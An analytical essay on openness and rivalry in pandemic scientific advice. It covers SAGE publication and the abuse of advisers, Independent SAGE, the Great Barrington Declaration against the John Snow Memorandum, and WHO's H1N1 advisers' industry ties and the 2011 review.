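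Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes preregistered experiments by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danish and half American. They found that being open about the negative features of COVID-19 vaccines made people less willing to accept them but increased trust. A health minister in the middle of a vaccination campaign would face the lower acceptance immediately, whereas the extra trust might matter most in the next campaign or crisis. This may help explain why governments are tempted to hold back unwelcome information even when they accept the general case for openness.

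*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of that group, about 61% felt that key information was missing, and about 91% blamed communication they could not understand. The survey covered only hesitant people, and they may have misjudged the causes of their own opinions. But if they are even roughly right, releasing hundreds of technical papers without a plain explanation would not have helped them much.

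All of this research concerns short messages rather than the publication of a committee's minutes. Few people read SAGE's documents themselves. Most heard about them from journalists, politicians or campaigners, who chose what to emphasise. The experiments also did not examine whether outside scientists caught errors or whether advisers became more guarded, and the effect on trust could build up or fade over months. The results do weaken the claim that admitting uncertainty ruins experts' reputations. SPI-M-O's practice of giving a range for R resembles the format that reduced trust the least. It is less clear how SAGE's verbal labels, such as "low confidence", affect trust, because the experiments tested vaguer wording.

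### Abuse of advisers

Whitty thought that publishing scientific advice "should be the default" but was more worried about publishing names. He told the Inquiry that if people target scientists or their families, the harm could outweigh the benefits of transparency, and the best scientists might refuse to advise.

He had reason to worry. In June 2021 two men assaulted him in a London park, and he needed close police protection for nine months. People threatened to cut the throats of Jonathan Van-Tam's family, and police asked the family in the middle of the night to move out for a few days. Newspaper photographers waited outside some advisers' houses. Devi Sridhar, a professor of public health who served unpaid on Scotland's advisory group, received death threats and was unsure whether she would serve on such a group again.

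How much of this came from publishing the list of participants is hard to determine. Whitty and Van-Tam were national figures because they spoke for the government on television, and keeping SAGE's membership secret would not have hidden them. A published list makes more difference to a little-known university scientist. The survey of abuse that GO-Science cites does not show the effect of publication, because nearly all the names were public by late 2021, when it was done, and there was no comparable group of unnamed advisers.

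Keeping names secret also causes problems, as WHO discovered when critics began to ask who sat on its H1N1 committee. It prevents outsiders from noticing when two universities dominate a modelling group, which was Leon Danon's complaint about SPI-M-O. The May 2020 arrangement was a reasonable compromise. It let participants ask to stay off the list, and only two names were missing. However, most of the worst abuse came later, and more people might decline to be named next time.

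Hallett recommended better protection for advisers. Their standard terms of appointment would include access to support services and advice on personal and online security, with a procedure for reporting specific threats. The UK Government said in March 2026 that SAGE participants already receive security advice, rules for dealing with the media and access to wellbeing services. Such help should make it easier to publish names, but it would not have prevented the attack on Whitty.

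### Recommendation 4 and the government's reply

In her fourth recommendation, in November 2025, Hallett said that in the most serious emergencies each of the UK's four governments should routinely publish its technical advice on scientific, economic and social matters at the earliest opportunity, along with the minutes of its expert groups. They could withhold material for good reasons such as commercial confidentiality, personal safety, national security or legal privilege. This would go well beyond SAGE's practice after May 2020, because it would cover economic advice and apply from the first days of a crisis.

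The government replied on 25 March 2026, agreeing that clear communication with the public was important. Its examples were a website on preparing for emergencies and health advice that the Chief Medical Officers had written for a national power cut. These are useful, but they tell people what to do without letting anyone check the reasoning behind the advice. On SAGE, the government cited 2024 guidance under which officials will publish papers and minutes "as and when appropriate", and added that GO-Science would try to do so as soon as practicable. The government of the day would decide whether to share technical advice, weighing the risks against the nature of the emergency, the maturity of the advice and public opinion.

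Releasing some advice could plainly do harm, but Hallett's exceptions for national security and personal safety would cover many such cases. The government's other grounds are harder to defend. Advice is always immature in the first weeks of an emergency, so ministers could withhold it on that ground during the period when outside scientists most needed to see it in 2020. Public opinion is an even worse ground, since it would let a government withhold advice simply because it expected people to be angry. Petersen's findings partly support the government, since candour can make people less willing to accept a useful vaccine. But they also suggest that a government loses some trust if it withholds bad news for that reason.

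Hallett noted that GO-Science's internal guidance now provides for publication from the start of an emergency, and officials may well follow it. But the government's reply set no deadline, even though SAGE routinely published within two weeks for most of the pandemic. The reply also did not commit ministers to publishing the economic advice they receive.

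## The case for rival expert groups

Publishing SAGE's papers let outsiders criticise them, but nobody had the job of doing so. People who favour competition want a second group of experts, with its own members and its own choice of questions, to work on the same problem as the official panel. They argue that everyone on a single panel can make the same mistake. Scientists who advise together often come from a few universities, rely on similar models and pick up the same hints about what ministers will accept. If a sceptic loses the argument, the minutes can leave out the dissenting view, as Mark Woolhouse complained.

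SAGE had at least one blind spot of this kind. John Edmunds's doubts about what ministers would accept slowed SPI-M-O's work on lockdowns. A group with no official sponsor would have had less reason to hold back. The university teams in SPI-M-O competed on a small scale when they compared their estimates of R, but they mostly worked on the same questions. They were therefore better able to catch a wrong estimate than a wrong assumption about which policies to study.

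Opponents of rival groups reply that conflicting advice confuses people who need to know what to do. Scientists who want a particular policy can present it as a finding, and ministers who dislike the official advice can look for an expert who disagrees with it. There may also be less disruptive ways to challenge a panel. Hallett thought including people with dissenting views in the official groups would help guard against groupthink. Transparency is the best protection, according to one submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), because it encourages other scientists to explain why the advisers are wrong.

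### Independent SAGE

David King, the UK's Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2000 to 2007, set up Independent SAGE in spring 2020 with The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation. In a Q&A for Independent SAGE, he said he had acted because there was "no open discussion whatsoever" of what the government was doing. About a dozen researchers held the group's first meeting by video on 4 May, and anyone could watch it on YouTube.

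The government released most SAGE participants' names on the same day. King said his group was making the government more open, according to Research Professional News' *Former chief scientist David King says the government seems to be listening*. The timing fits his claim, but Patrick Vallance had already started the publication process.

From June 2020, the group held weekly public briefings at which members went through the latest data and answered questions from journalists and the public. It also met privately on Thursday evenings. King told *Science*, in an interview on the Pulitzer Center's website, that he did not think every advisory meeting should be public. By December 2023, when the group stopped most of its activity, Independent SAGE's unpaid scientists had produced 62 reports and held 139 live briefings.

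Its members usually wanted the government to do more to stop infections. In May 2020 they said it was unsafe to reopen England's schools on 1 June, and estimated that waiting two more weeks might halve children's risk of infection. They wanted financial help for people who had to isolate, and contact tracing run by local public health teams. In July they called for a "zero COVID" strategy, which meant eliminating spread within the country instead of keeping it at a level hospitals could manage.

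Critics said this was campaigning under the name of science. The members more or less accepted that they were campaigning. In an account of their first year, they described themselves as advocates for particular policies and rejected a strict separation between science and politics. Scientists are entitled to campaign, but the group's name made it easy to mistake for a second SAGE, whose participants were supposed to leave policy to ministers.

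In May 2020, during a row over a lockdown journey by Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, five opposition politicians also wrote to King to ask for Independent SAGE's opinion on the headlines. The group published the exchange on its website as *Open letter from opposition parties to Sir David King and his reply* (2020). Lucas, Davey and colleagues wrote that people needed confidence in those setting the rules. That was a reasonable concern, but a group that answers such letters will struggle to persuade the government's supporters that it is neutral.

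Independent SAGE was also less of a rival than it appeared. Two of its members, Susan Michie and Stephen Reicher, were also in SAGE's behavioural science group. Independent SAGE did no modelling and mostly used results from SAGE's modellers, so it could not independently check their numbers. It contributed more by bringing in public health specialists and asking teachers, unions and local officials how a policy would work in practice.

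Sweden had a similar group, the Science Forum COVID-19, formed in June 2020. According to *Evaluation of science advice during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, its roughly 40 physicians and scientists wrote and spoke publicly about subjects such as masks and airborne spread, on which Swedish policy differed from advice elsewhere.

### The Downing Street meeting of 20 September 2020

Scientists who thought the restrictions went too far were able to make their case directly to the Prime Minister. In September 2020, as cases rose again, Johnson called a video meeting on whether and how the government should intervene. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *COVID-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (2023) lists five scientists besides Vallance and Chris Whitty. Edmunds and Angela McLean took part in SAGE. Sunetra Gupta, an epidemiologist, and Carl Heneghan, a physician who directed the Centre for Evidence-Based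 Medicine, were both Oxford professors and critics of lockdown. The fifth was Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist.

An invitation released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) shows that Downing Street asked each scientist for a one-page note by the afternoon before the meeting and told them to keep the meeting confidential. Gupta proposed protecting vulnerable people while those at low risk built up immunity, but acknowledged that nobody could measure how close the population was to having enough immunity. Edmunds argued for a fast, large response and presented data showing that delay would lead to far more cases. Tegnell said the government should intervene, and called it a myth that Sweden had done nothing.

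Participants remember the discussion differently. Johnson (2023), in *Written Statement of Boris Johnson*, said he was willing to be persuaded but that the sceptics did not argue their case very hard and seemed to agree with SAGE when pressed. He came away with more confidence in his official advisers. Gupta (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Sunetra Gupta*, recalled that Johnson questioned each scientist but left no opportunity for a panel discussion. Afterwards, Gupta and Heneghan wrote to officials and offered to return for a "robust and open debate" with the Cabinet.

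Gupta also counted everyone except Edmunds as broadly in favour of Tegnell's approach, which she considered effectively the same as her own. Tegnell's note does not support her comparison. It describes breaking chains of transmission, tracing contacts and acting on restaurants and large gatherings, all ways to slow the virus among the whole population.

It is hard to say how much the meeting influenced policy. On 21 September SAGE listed a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown, among measures to consider immediately. Johnson chose milder restrictions the next day. According to evidence quoted by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Cummings told MPs that the Prime Minister had by then been listening to people who believed the country already had herd immunity. Johnson said he wanted to give an existing limit on gatherings a chance to work. Hello Rayo's *Covid Inquiry* reported that the Inquiry later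 found a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened or even avoided the second national lockdown.

Johnson heard rival experts but gave them little chance to test each other's claims. If the scientists had questioned one another and the government had published their notes, Gupta would have had to explain how shielding would work, and outsiders could have judged her answer.

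### The Great Barrington Declaration

Two weeks later, on 4 October 2020, Gupta took her argument to the public. She signed the *Great Barrington Declaration* (2020) in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, with Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician at Harvard, and Jay Bhattacharya, a physician and health economist at Stanford. They called their policy "focused protection".

The Great Barrington Declaration began with the harm lockdowns were doing, including fewer childhood vaccinations and cancer screenings, worse outcomes from heart disease, and declining mental health. It said that working-class and younger people suffered most, and called keeping students out of school "a grave injustice". It also said that some of this damage would be irreparable if governments kept lockdowns in place until a vaccine was available.

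Their alternative depended on herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for the rate of new infections to be stable. In the simplest model, the immune share of the population must reach 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. If R₀ is 3, that share is two-thirds. Gupta believed the true threshold could be lower, because people differ in how easily they catch the virus and may have some protection from earlier coronaviruses.

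The three scientists argued that every population would eventually reach herd immunity, with or without a vaccine, so governments should try to reduce deaths and social harm until then. They said the risk of death was more than a thousand times higher for the old and infirm than for the young. In their view, if mainly low-risk people caught the virus, immunity would build up with few deaths, and the danger to everyone else would fall.

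Schools, restaurants and sport would therefore reopen, and low-risk adults would live normally, apart from simple precautions such as staying at home when ill. Care homes would use staff who had already had COVID-19 and frequently test other staff and visitors. Retired people living at home would have groceries delivered and meet relatives outdoors. The Declaration said a detailed plan could cover multigenerational households but did not include such a plan.

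Gupta later presented focused protection as the cautious choice. She argued that lockdowns were certain to cause harm while their benefits were unclear, so a government unsure how well it could slow the virus should concentrate on protecting the people most likely to die. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who co-signed, explained in *COVID-19* that he had thought a vaccine would arrive too late to prevent enormous harm.

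Lenzer reported in the BMJ article *Covid-19* that almost 6,300 people had signed the declaration as medical practitioners or public health scientists by 7 October. By August 2023 the total, including members of the public, was about 937,000. Signatories chose their own category on a web form, so these totals are poor evidence of what experts thought. PolitiFact noted that the declaration was drafted after a meeting hosted by a libertarian think-tank. Critics used this to question the authors' motives. Gupta said that the think-tank had only provided a venue and that she strongly supported the welfare state.

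### The John Snow Memorandum

Alwan, Burgess and colleagues (2020) published the main reply, *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic*, in *The Lancet* on 14 October 2020. They named it the John Snow Memorandum, after the doctor who traced a cholera outbreak to a London water pump in 1854. The 31 authors included Rochelle Walensky and Marc Lipsitch of Harvard, Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish government, and several people who belonged to Independent SAGE or later joined it.

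The John Snow Memorandum called the herd-immunity plan a "dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". COVID-19 was several times deadlier than seasonal flu and could leave young, healthy people with lasting illness. If it spread freely among the young, it would also fill hospitals and reach older people. In some regions as much as 30% of the population was vulnerable, and the memorandum called it impractical and unethical to isolate so many people for long. Nobody knew how long immunity lasted. If immunity faded, epidemics would recur and the vulnerable would remain in danger indefinitely.

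The group acknowledged that lockdowns had done serious harm. It wanted governments to keep some restrictions briefly while improving testing, tracing and support for isolation. Dominic Pimenta, a signatory who had treated COVID-19 patients in intensive care, described lockdown as a last resort. He also denied that scientists were really divided, a claim that was hard to defend when thousands had signed the other document.

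Gupta rejected the argument about fading immunity. She argued that people who had recovered could catch the virus again but would usually stay protected against severe disease, as happens with other coronaviruses. She thought many parts of the UK had already come a long way towards herd immunity in the first wave. She accepted that asking how focused protection would work in practice was reasonable, but said her critics had responded with ridicule instead of serious debate. She also maintained that focused protection would have cost a fraction of what governments spent on lockdowns.

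### Could governments have shielded the vulnerable?

The Declaration was right about the importance of age. *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19* (Levin, Hanage and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the virus killed about 0.002% of infected ten-year-olds and 15% of infected 85-year-olds. William Hanage also helped to write the Memorandum. But the estimate for 55-year-olds was 0.4%, or one death in 250 infections. A government following the Declaration would have had to shield a large share of the workforce or accept many deaths among middle-aged people.

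Britain's experience of shielding was discouraging. In spring 2020 the government advised people with certain serious conditions to stay at home. Jani, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of COVID-19 outcomes among shielded and non-shielded populations*, studied 1.3 million people in the west of Scotland. Confirmed infection was about eight times as common among people on the shielding list as among low-risk people, though those on the list were tested far more, which exaggerates the difference. About three-quarters of the deaths were attributable to a moderate-risk group, which included everyone aged 70 or over who was not on the list.

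Supporters of focused protection can fairly say that shielding was hurried and that their scheme would have had more money and better care for old people. But shielding took place during a lockdown, when less virus was circulating than the Declaration would have allowed. If the rest of the country had been living normally, care workers, nurses and relatives would have been much more likely to bring the virus to the people being shielded.

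Smith, Yates and Ashby (2022) modelled the shielding policy in *Critical weaknesses in shielding strategies for COVID-19*. In the model, infections among lower-risk people overwhelmed hospitals even with perfect shielding, and deaths rose by more than 150% when shielding was 20% less effective. Kit Yates belonged to Independent SAGE, and the results depend on assumptions about how people mix, but the first test favoured the policy by assuming perfect shielding.

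The second wave also suggests that Britain was much further from herd immunity than Gupta believed. The UK's official death toll rose from about 42,000 at the start of October 2020 to more than 126,000 by the end of March 2021, despite two further lockdowns in England. Gupta attributes the second wave to the season and to fading immunity. If so, her plan had another problem, because anyone it had protected from infection would have had no immunity when the virus returned.

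Vaccines solved that problem sooner than Hulme expected. The first strong trial results came five weeks after the Declaration, and by mid-February 2021 the UK had given a first dose to about 15 million people, mostly the old and the ill. Avoiding infection for four months was therefore worth a great deal to a vulnerable person. *The COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) observed that the case for letting the virus spread quickly lost its importance once vaccines arrived. The three scientists could not have known when a vaccine would arrive, but their plan would have done the most damage if one came soon, and several were already in late-stage trials.

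Gupta was closer to the truth about immunity in people who had recovered. Later research found that past infection gave good protection against severe disease for at least ten months, though much less against catching Omicron. The Declaration also had good reason to press governments about schools. Neither point shows that governments could have kept the virus away from millions of vulnerable people while it spread among everyone else.

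### The emails at the National Institutes of Health

On 6 October 2020 the three authors met Alex Azar, the US health secretary. Two days later Francis Collins emailed Anthony Fauci. Collins directed the National Institutes of Health, the government agency that funds much of America's medical research, and Fauci ran its infectious disease institute. In the email, Collins called the authors "fringe epidemiologists" and said there needed to be "a quick and devastating published take down" of their premises. Fauci sent him a critical article from *Wired* magazine. The public learned of the exchange in December 2021 through a freedom of information request.

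Collins was entitled to think the plan dangerous and to ask for a rebuttal. He said much the same in public, telling *The Washington Post* that it was not mainstream science. But he also led the agency that many American epidemiologists depended on for grants, and a young researcher who partly agreed with Bhattacharya might sensibly have kept quiet. The emails do not show that Collins threatened anyone's funding, but they do show that he decided on the answer before organising the argument, when he could have asked the NIH to hold a public debate between the two sides.

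Bhattacharya and Kulldorff later joined a lawsuit that accused federal officials of pressing social media companies to suppress their views. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek a court order against the government, so it did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

### Citations and followers

John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, tried to measure whether the Declaration's supporters were a fringe. *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow signatories for COVID-19 strategy* (2022) compared 47 key signatories of the Declaration with 34 of the Memorandum. It found that 21 of the Declaration's signatories (45%) and 15 of the Memorandum's (44%) were among the most-cited scientists in their fields. The Memorandum's signatories were much more visible on Twitter. By April 2021 all 34 had personal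 accounts, and ten had more than 50,000 followers. Of the Declaration's 47, 19 had accounts and three had that many followers. Ioannidis suggested that this difference might have made the Memorandum look like the dominant view.

The study is weak evidence for that conclusion. Citations accumulate over a long career in any subject, and the Declaration's co-signers included a biophysicist, a finance professor and a philosopher. Ioannidis counted Twitter followers six months after the two documents appeared, by which time the controversy had made some people famous. He did not count other kinds of influence, such as television appearances or meetings with ministers, of which the Declaration's authors had several. He had also criticised lockdowns himself, which does not invalidate the numbers but may have affected what he chose to measure. The paper does show that "fringe" was a poor description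 of the signatories' careers, but finding out how many epidemiologists agreed with them would have taken a survey.

### Signatories in office

People from both sides have since run American health agencies. Walensky directed the CDC from January 2021 to June 2023, and Lipsitch helped set up its new forecasting centre. In 2022 Walensky admitted that the CDC's performance in the pandemic had fallen short of expectations, and began reorganising the agency to release data and plain guidance faster.

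Bhattacharya became director of the NIH in April 2025 and promised to protect scientific dissent. That June, several hundred NIH staff backed a "Bethesda Declaration", named in imitation of his own, to protest that the agency had cancelled about 2,100 research grants for political reasons. Bhattacharya said that they misunderstood his policies but that respectful dissent was productive, and he later met some of them. In February 2026 he also became acting head of the CDC, where much of the official advice had changed since 2025.

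Kulldorff joined the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in June 2025, after the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had dismissed all its previous members. He chaired it until December, when he moved to a post in the health department. Cody Meissner, a paediatrician who had co-signed the Declaration in 2020, also joined in June and was the only member to vote against ending the use of flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. The two signatories evidently held different views of vaccines.

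Neither side has conceded the main point. Gupta told the Inquiry that people were coming to accept her ideas. A commentary in UnHerd (2025) called the conclusion of Hallett's November 2025 report predetermined and accused her of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. Collins said in 2021 that the plan would have killed hundreds of thousands of people and that he would not apologise for opposing it. But in 2023 he accepted that public health officials had given too little weight to the damage restrictions did to jobs, schooling and ordinary life, which had been the Declaration's first complaint.

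American politicians have chosen between the two camps, much as opponents of rival groups feared. Joe Biden's administration appointed people who had signed the Memorandum, and Donald Trump's appointed people who had signed the Declaration. Neither administration required both groups to answer the same questions and defend their estimates in front of each other.

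## Did industry ties distort the H1N1 advice?

The main suspicion about scientific advice after the H1N1 pandemic was that money had distorted it. Governments had bought huge quantities of vaccine and antiviral drugs against a virus that gave most people a mild illness, and WHO would not name the experts who had advised Margaret Chan to declare a pandemic. Some critics concluded that drug companies had influenced her decision.

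They make three separate claims: that WHO's advisers had financial ties to the industry, that WHO kept those ties from the public, and that the ties changed its decisions. The advisers have confirmed many of the ties, and WHO withheld them for long periods. Nobody has produced direct evidence that the ties led Chan to declare a pandemic.

### The accusations

Press criticism began in July 2009, a month after the declaration. According to WHO's 2011 review of the pandemic, WHO first replied to the charge of industry influence almost five months later, on 3 December. That month Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, proposed an inquiry into "faked pandemics" at the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and its Assembly is made up of national parliamentarians. The Assembly's health committee gave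 the inquiry to Paul Flynn, a British Labour MP.

Two sets of findings came out together in early June 2010. Cohen and Carter (2010), in *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, reported a joint investigation into the finances of the experts behind WHO's pandemic plans, carried out by the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London. Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, accused WHO and European governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. He also suspected that manufacturers had exerted undue influence. Several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" for vaccine that would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic.

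France was Flynn's clearest example of waste. It ordered 94 million doses, cancelled 50 million and had vaccinated only 5.7 million people by March 2010. The vaccines cost France €365 million, and it still held 25 million doses that would expire at the end of the year. Poland had declined to buy large quantities. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, said manufacturers wanted two to three times the price of seasonal flu vaccine and expected the government to accept all liability for side effects.

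Much of the vaccine surplus had nothing to do with influence on WHO. Governments had planned for two doses per person, but tests showed that one was usually enough. Many people had also lost interest by the time the vaccine arrived. Flynn said some countries had taken the two-dose figure from the manufacturers, which is a fairer ground for complaint.

The full Assembly debated his report on 24 June. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), said the Assembly was "alarmed" at how WHO and European authorities had handled the pandemic. It passed by 60 votes to one, with one abstention, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010). Most of the Assembly's more than 300 members did not vote.

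### What ties the advisers had

The best-documented ties concern guidance that WHO published five years before the pandemic. In October 2002, WHO invited influenza experts to Geneva to work out how countries should use vaccines and antivirals in a pandemic. Representatives of the manufacturers Roche and Aventis Pasteur also attended. Roche makes the antiviral oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu, and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) makes its rival, zanamivir.

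WHO published the guidelines in 2004. Fred Hayden, an American influenza specialist, wrote the part on antivirals, which said that countries planning to use them would need to stockpile in advance. He confirmed to Cohen and Carter that Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. Arnold Monto of the University of Michigan wrote the annex on vaccines while receiving fees and research support from both Roche and GSK. Karl Nicholson of the University of Leicester, who wrote a third annex, had also taken money from both companies, though he said his financial relations with Roche ended in 2001.

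A 1999 WHO pandemic plan named the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza as a collaborator without mentioning that all of the group's funding came from Roche and other influenza drug makers. The group later lobbied politicians, and its policy plan for 2006–10 encouraged governments to stockpile antivirals. The group's chair, Albert Osterhaus, said there was a "clear firewall" between it and its funders. Roche had a marketing plan to "align Roche with credible third party advocates".

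These ties may have affected the advice on antivirals. The evidence for the drugs was thin. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir in 1999, but the agency's managers approved it anyway. Hayden was a main author of a Roche-sponsored study which claimed that oseltamivir cut hospital admissions by 60%. Reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, could not verify that result. When they finally obtained the full trial reports, they concluded in 2014 that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

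However, 22 scientists and officials contributed to the 2004 guidelines, and they were preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which had killed well over half of the people known to have caught it. Stockpiling a mediocre drug might have seemed worthwhile against such a virus, regardless of who was paying Hayden. Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, defended WHO's choice of authors in CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010). He said that few researchers worked on flu antivirals and that leaving out those with company links would "exclude the universe of expertise".

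Members of the Emergency Committee that advised Chan in 2009 also had industry ties. WHO released their names and interests on 10 August 2010, the day it declared the pandemic over. The table gives the main interests listed on WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*.

| Expert | Employer | Declared interest |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold Monto | University of Michigan | Consultancies for GSK, Novartis, Roche, Baxter and Sanofi, each worth less than $10,000 |
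| Nancy Cox | CDC | Money for her unit's vaccine and virus work from an international federation of drug manufacturers |
| Maria Zambon | UK Health Protection Agency | Contracts for her laboratory from vaccine makers including Sanofi, Novartis, CSL, Baxter and GSK |
| Neil Ferguson (adviser to the committee) | Imperial College London | Consultancies for Roche, Novartis and GSK that ended in 2007, worth less than $7,000 in total that year |

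The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *WHO swine flu advisors declare links to drug companies* (2010) also listed John Wood, of the UK's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control. Wood had earlier said he had no personal conflict, but that his institute had to work closely with manufacturers to test their products. The list seems to have been incomplete at first. A copy in Knowledge Ecology International's *WHO releases names of experts and advisor to the Emergency Committee* omits Novartis from Ferguson's entry.

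Monto and Ferguson had personally received fees. Cox, Zambon and Wood worked for public laboratories that help manufacturers turn a new virus into a vaccine. An influenza committee would be hard to assemble without people from such places. WHO concluded that none of the interests was serious enough to exclude anyone.

### What WHO kept from the public

The three experts who wrote the 2004 guidelines had not hidden their ties. Monto and Nicholson had declared theirs in medical journals, and all three said that WHO required experts at its meetings to fill in declaration forms. But WHO did not publish the interests with the guidelines, and when Cohen and Carter asked for the forms, Chan's office refused to release them. Steven Miles, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that health officials in a country such as Nepal might rely on WHO's guidance without access to the journals.

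WHO also treated its advisers inconsistently. It published the names and a summary of the interests of its standing vaccine advisory group, but kept the Emergency Committee's membership secret. As a result, people assumed that the vaccine group had advised on the pandemic alert, and journalists abused its members, according to its chair, David Salisbury.

John Mackenzie, the Emergency Committee's chair, agreed with WHO that secrecy protected the members. He had advised WHO during the SARS outbreak and remembered pressure from drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and governments. In *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* (2010), Chan said that the members had welcomed anonymity. But when WHO's reviewers later asked the committee for its views, five of the nine people who replied thought WHO should publish the names, and four, including Mackenzie, did not. KFF reported that Ferguson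 had told *Nature* he would have been "perfectly happy" for his name to be public.

In her editorial *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (2010), the BMJ's editor, Fiona Godlee, argued that disclosure was not enough and that WHO should exclude experts with industry links from decisions, though it could still consult them. Nicholson had told Cohen and Carter that shutting such experts out of discussions could deprive WHO of important new information, since these experts and the companies hold some of the most relevant knowledge. Godlee's proposal addresses most of this concern, because experts can present information without voting on how to use it. WHO had adopted similar rules for its guidelines in 2003, but without public disclosure, outsiders could not tell whether it was following them.

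### Whether the ties changed the decision

Cohen and Carter wrote that declaring the pandemic "triggered the contracts" for vaccine, and asked whether manufacturers had supporters inside the Emergency Committee. The timing does not fit the first claim well. Butler's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims* reports that the UK, France, Canada and several other countries had placed large orders weeks before the declaration on 11 June 2009. On 22 May the United States ordered $649 million worth of the vaccine's active ingredient and $283 million of adjuvant, which strengthens the body's response to the vaccine. Cohen and Carter conceded the point about timing.

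Butler also said that the committee could not have influenced these orders in any way. That is a little too strong, because the committee had been advising Chan since 25 April and its early advice may have encouraged governments to buy. Some dormant contracts also depended on the 11 June declaration, but the manufacturers had less at stake in it than the BMJ implied.

If they pressed for an early declaration, they had little success. Mackenzie recalled that several countries made "quite an impassioned plea" in May for WHO to wait until it had good evidence of sustained spread elsewhere. Flynn himself noted that China, Britain, Japan and others had urged caution. Some members told the reviewers that WHO had waited too long, and none who replied thought it had acted too soon. The virus had reached dozens of countries by the time the committee unanimously advised Chan to declare a pandemic.

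Chan wrote, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision making." She said the decisions rested on virological and epidemiological criteria that would be hard to bend for any motive, but she accepted that WHO needed stricter rules for dealing with industry.

Another defence of the committee's members, and of Ferguson as their adviser, is that they did not advise on products, which is mostly right. The committee's formal recommendations concerned surveillance, borders and travel, and the separate vaccine group advised on who should be vaccinated. But in April 2009 the committee also advised WHO to help develop a vaccine against the new virus. Manufacturers could profit from such advice, or from the declaration of a pandemic, even if no member recommended a particular brand.

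WHO's reviewers interviewed staff, advisers and industry representatives, read internal documents, and found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions or tried to. The committee members who answered the reviewers' questions said they had not noticed any pressure from third parties. This is good evidence against a deliberate scheme, but weaker evidence against unconscious bias, which leaves no documents and which the people affected may not notice.

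Bias can also arise without any payment from a company. Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the review, had written in 1978 about an earlier swine flu scare in the United States. He warned that expert panels drawn from the "influenza fraternity" were prone to groupthink because their members had known each other for so long, and he wanted competent scientists from outside the field to check their reasoning. People who have spent their careers preparing for a terrible pandemic may be quick to conclude that one has begun, and publishing their consultancy fees would do little to correct that bias. Flynn sensibly quoted Fineberg when he asked WHO to bring in experts with contrary views.

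### The disputed definition of a pandemic

Until 4 May 2009, WHO stated on its website that an influenza pandemic caused "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". It then removed the phrase and wrote instead that pandemics could be mild or severe. Wodarg argued that WHO could not have declared H1N1 a pandemic without this change. A WHO spokeswoman said the old wording had been an error.

According to WHO's review, the official definition of a pandemic had depended only on how far a virus spread, regardless of the website's wording. WHO had finished revising its formal guidance in February 2009, after two years of consultation and before anyone knew about the new virus, but did not post it until 25 April. The web page changed because a manager checking the site during the emergency noticed that it used "pandemic" and "H5N1 pandemic" interchangeably.

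Wodarg was therefore probably wrong about the effect of the edit. But WHO made the edit without notice or explanation, five weeks before declaring a pandemic, and then insisted that the definition had never changed. Anyone who had read the old page had good reason to be suspicious. The old wording also helps explain the alarm in June, since people who had learned that pandemics kill enormous numbers would expect this one to do the same. The reviewers criticised WHO for not admitting its part in the confusion.

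### The 2011 review

Chan proposed an outside review in January 2010, and it began work that April with 29 members from every region of the world. Fineberg was president of the US Institute of Medicine. Many other members were senior officials in health ministries or national public health agencies, including the American and Chinese centres for disease control.

Critics doubted that the panel would be independent. Cohen and Carter counted 13 members who were on the roster from which WHO picks its emergency committees. Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee, was also on the panel and so would have been judging his own work. Medical Xpress (2010) reported fears that government employees and trusted WHO advisers would whitewash any failures. Mackenzie later resigned from the panel, which removed the most obvious conflict, and gave evidence to it as a witness. Three other members also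 left.

The panel heard testimony in sessions open to journalists and deliberated in private. Flynn, Godlee and executives from Roche, Novartis and Sanofi Pasteur gave evidence. WHO gave the members full access to its internal documents, though they had to sign non-disclosure agreements to see confidential legal papers. The panel did not assess what individual countries had done or whether the response was worth its cost, so it could test Flynn's charge of undue influence but not his charge of waste.

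The final report, in 2011, praised much of WHO's work. Laboratories had developed the first candidate vaccine viruses within 32 days of the international emergency declaration, and WHO had sent antivirals to 72 countries. The reviewers found "no evidence of malfeasance". They also rejected the argument that commercial influence must explain WHO's actions, reasoning that public health officials are trained to prevent deaths and would usually rather do too much than too little.

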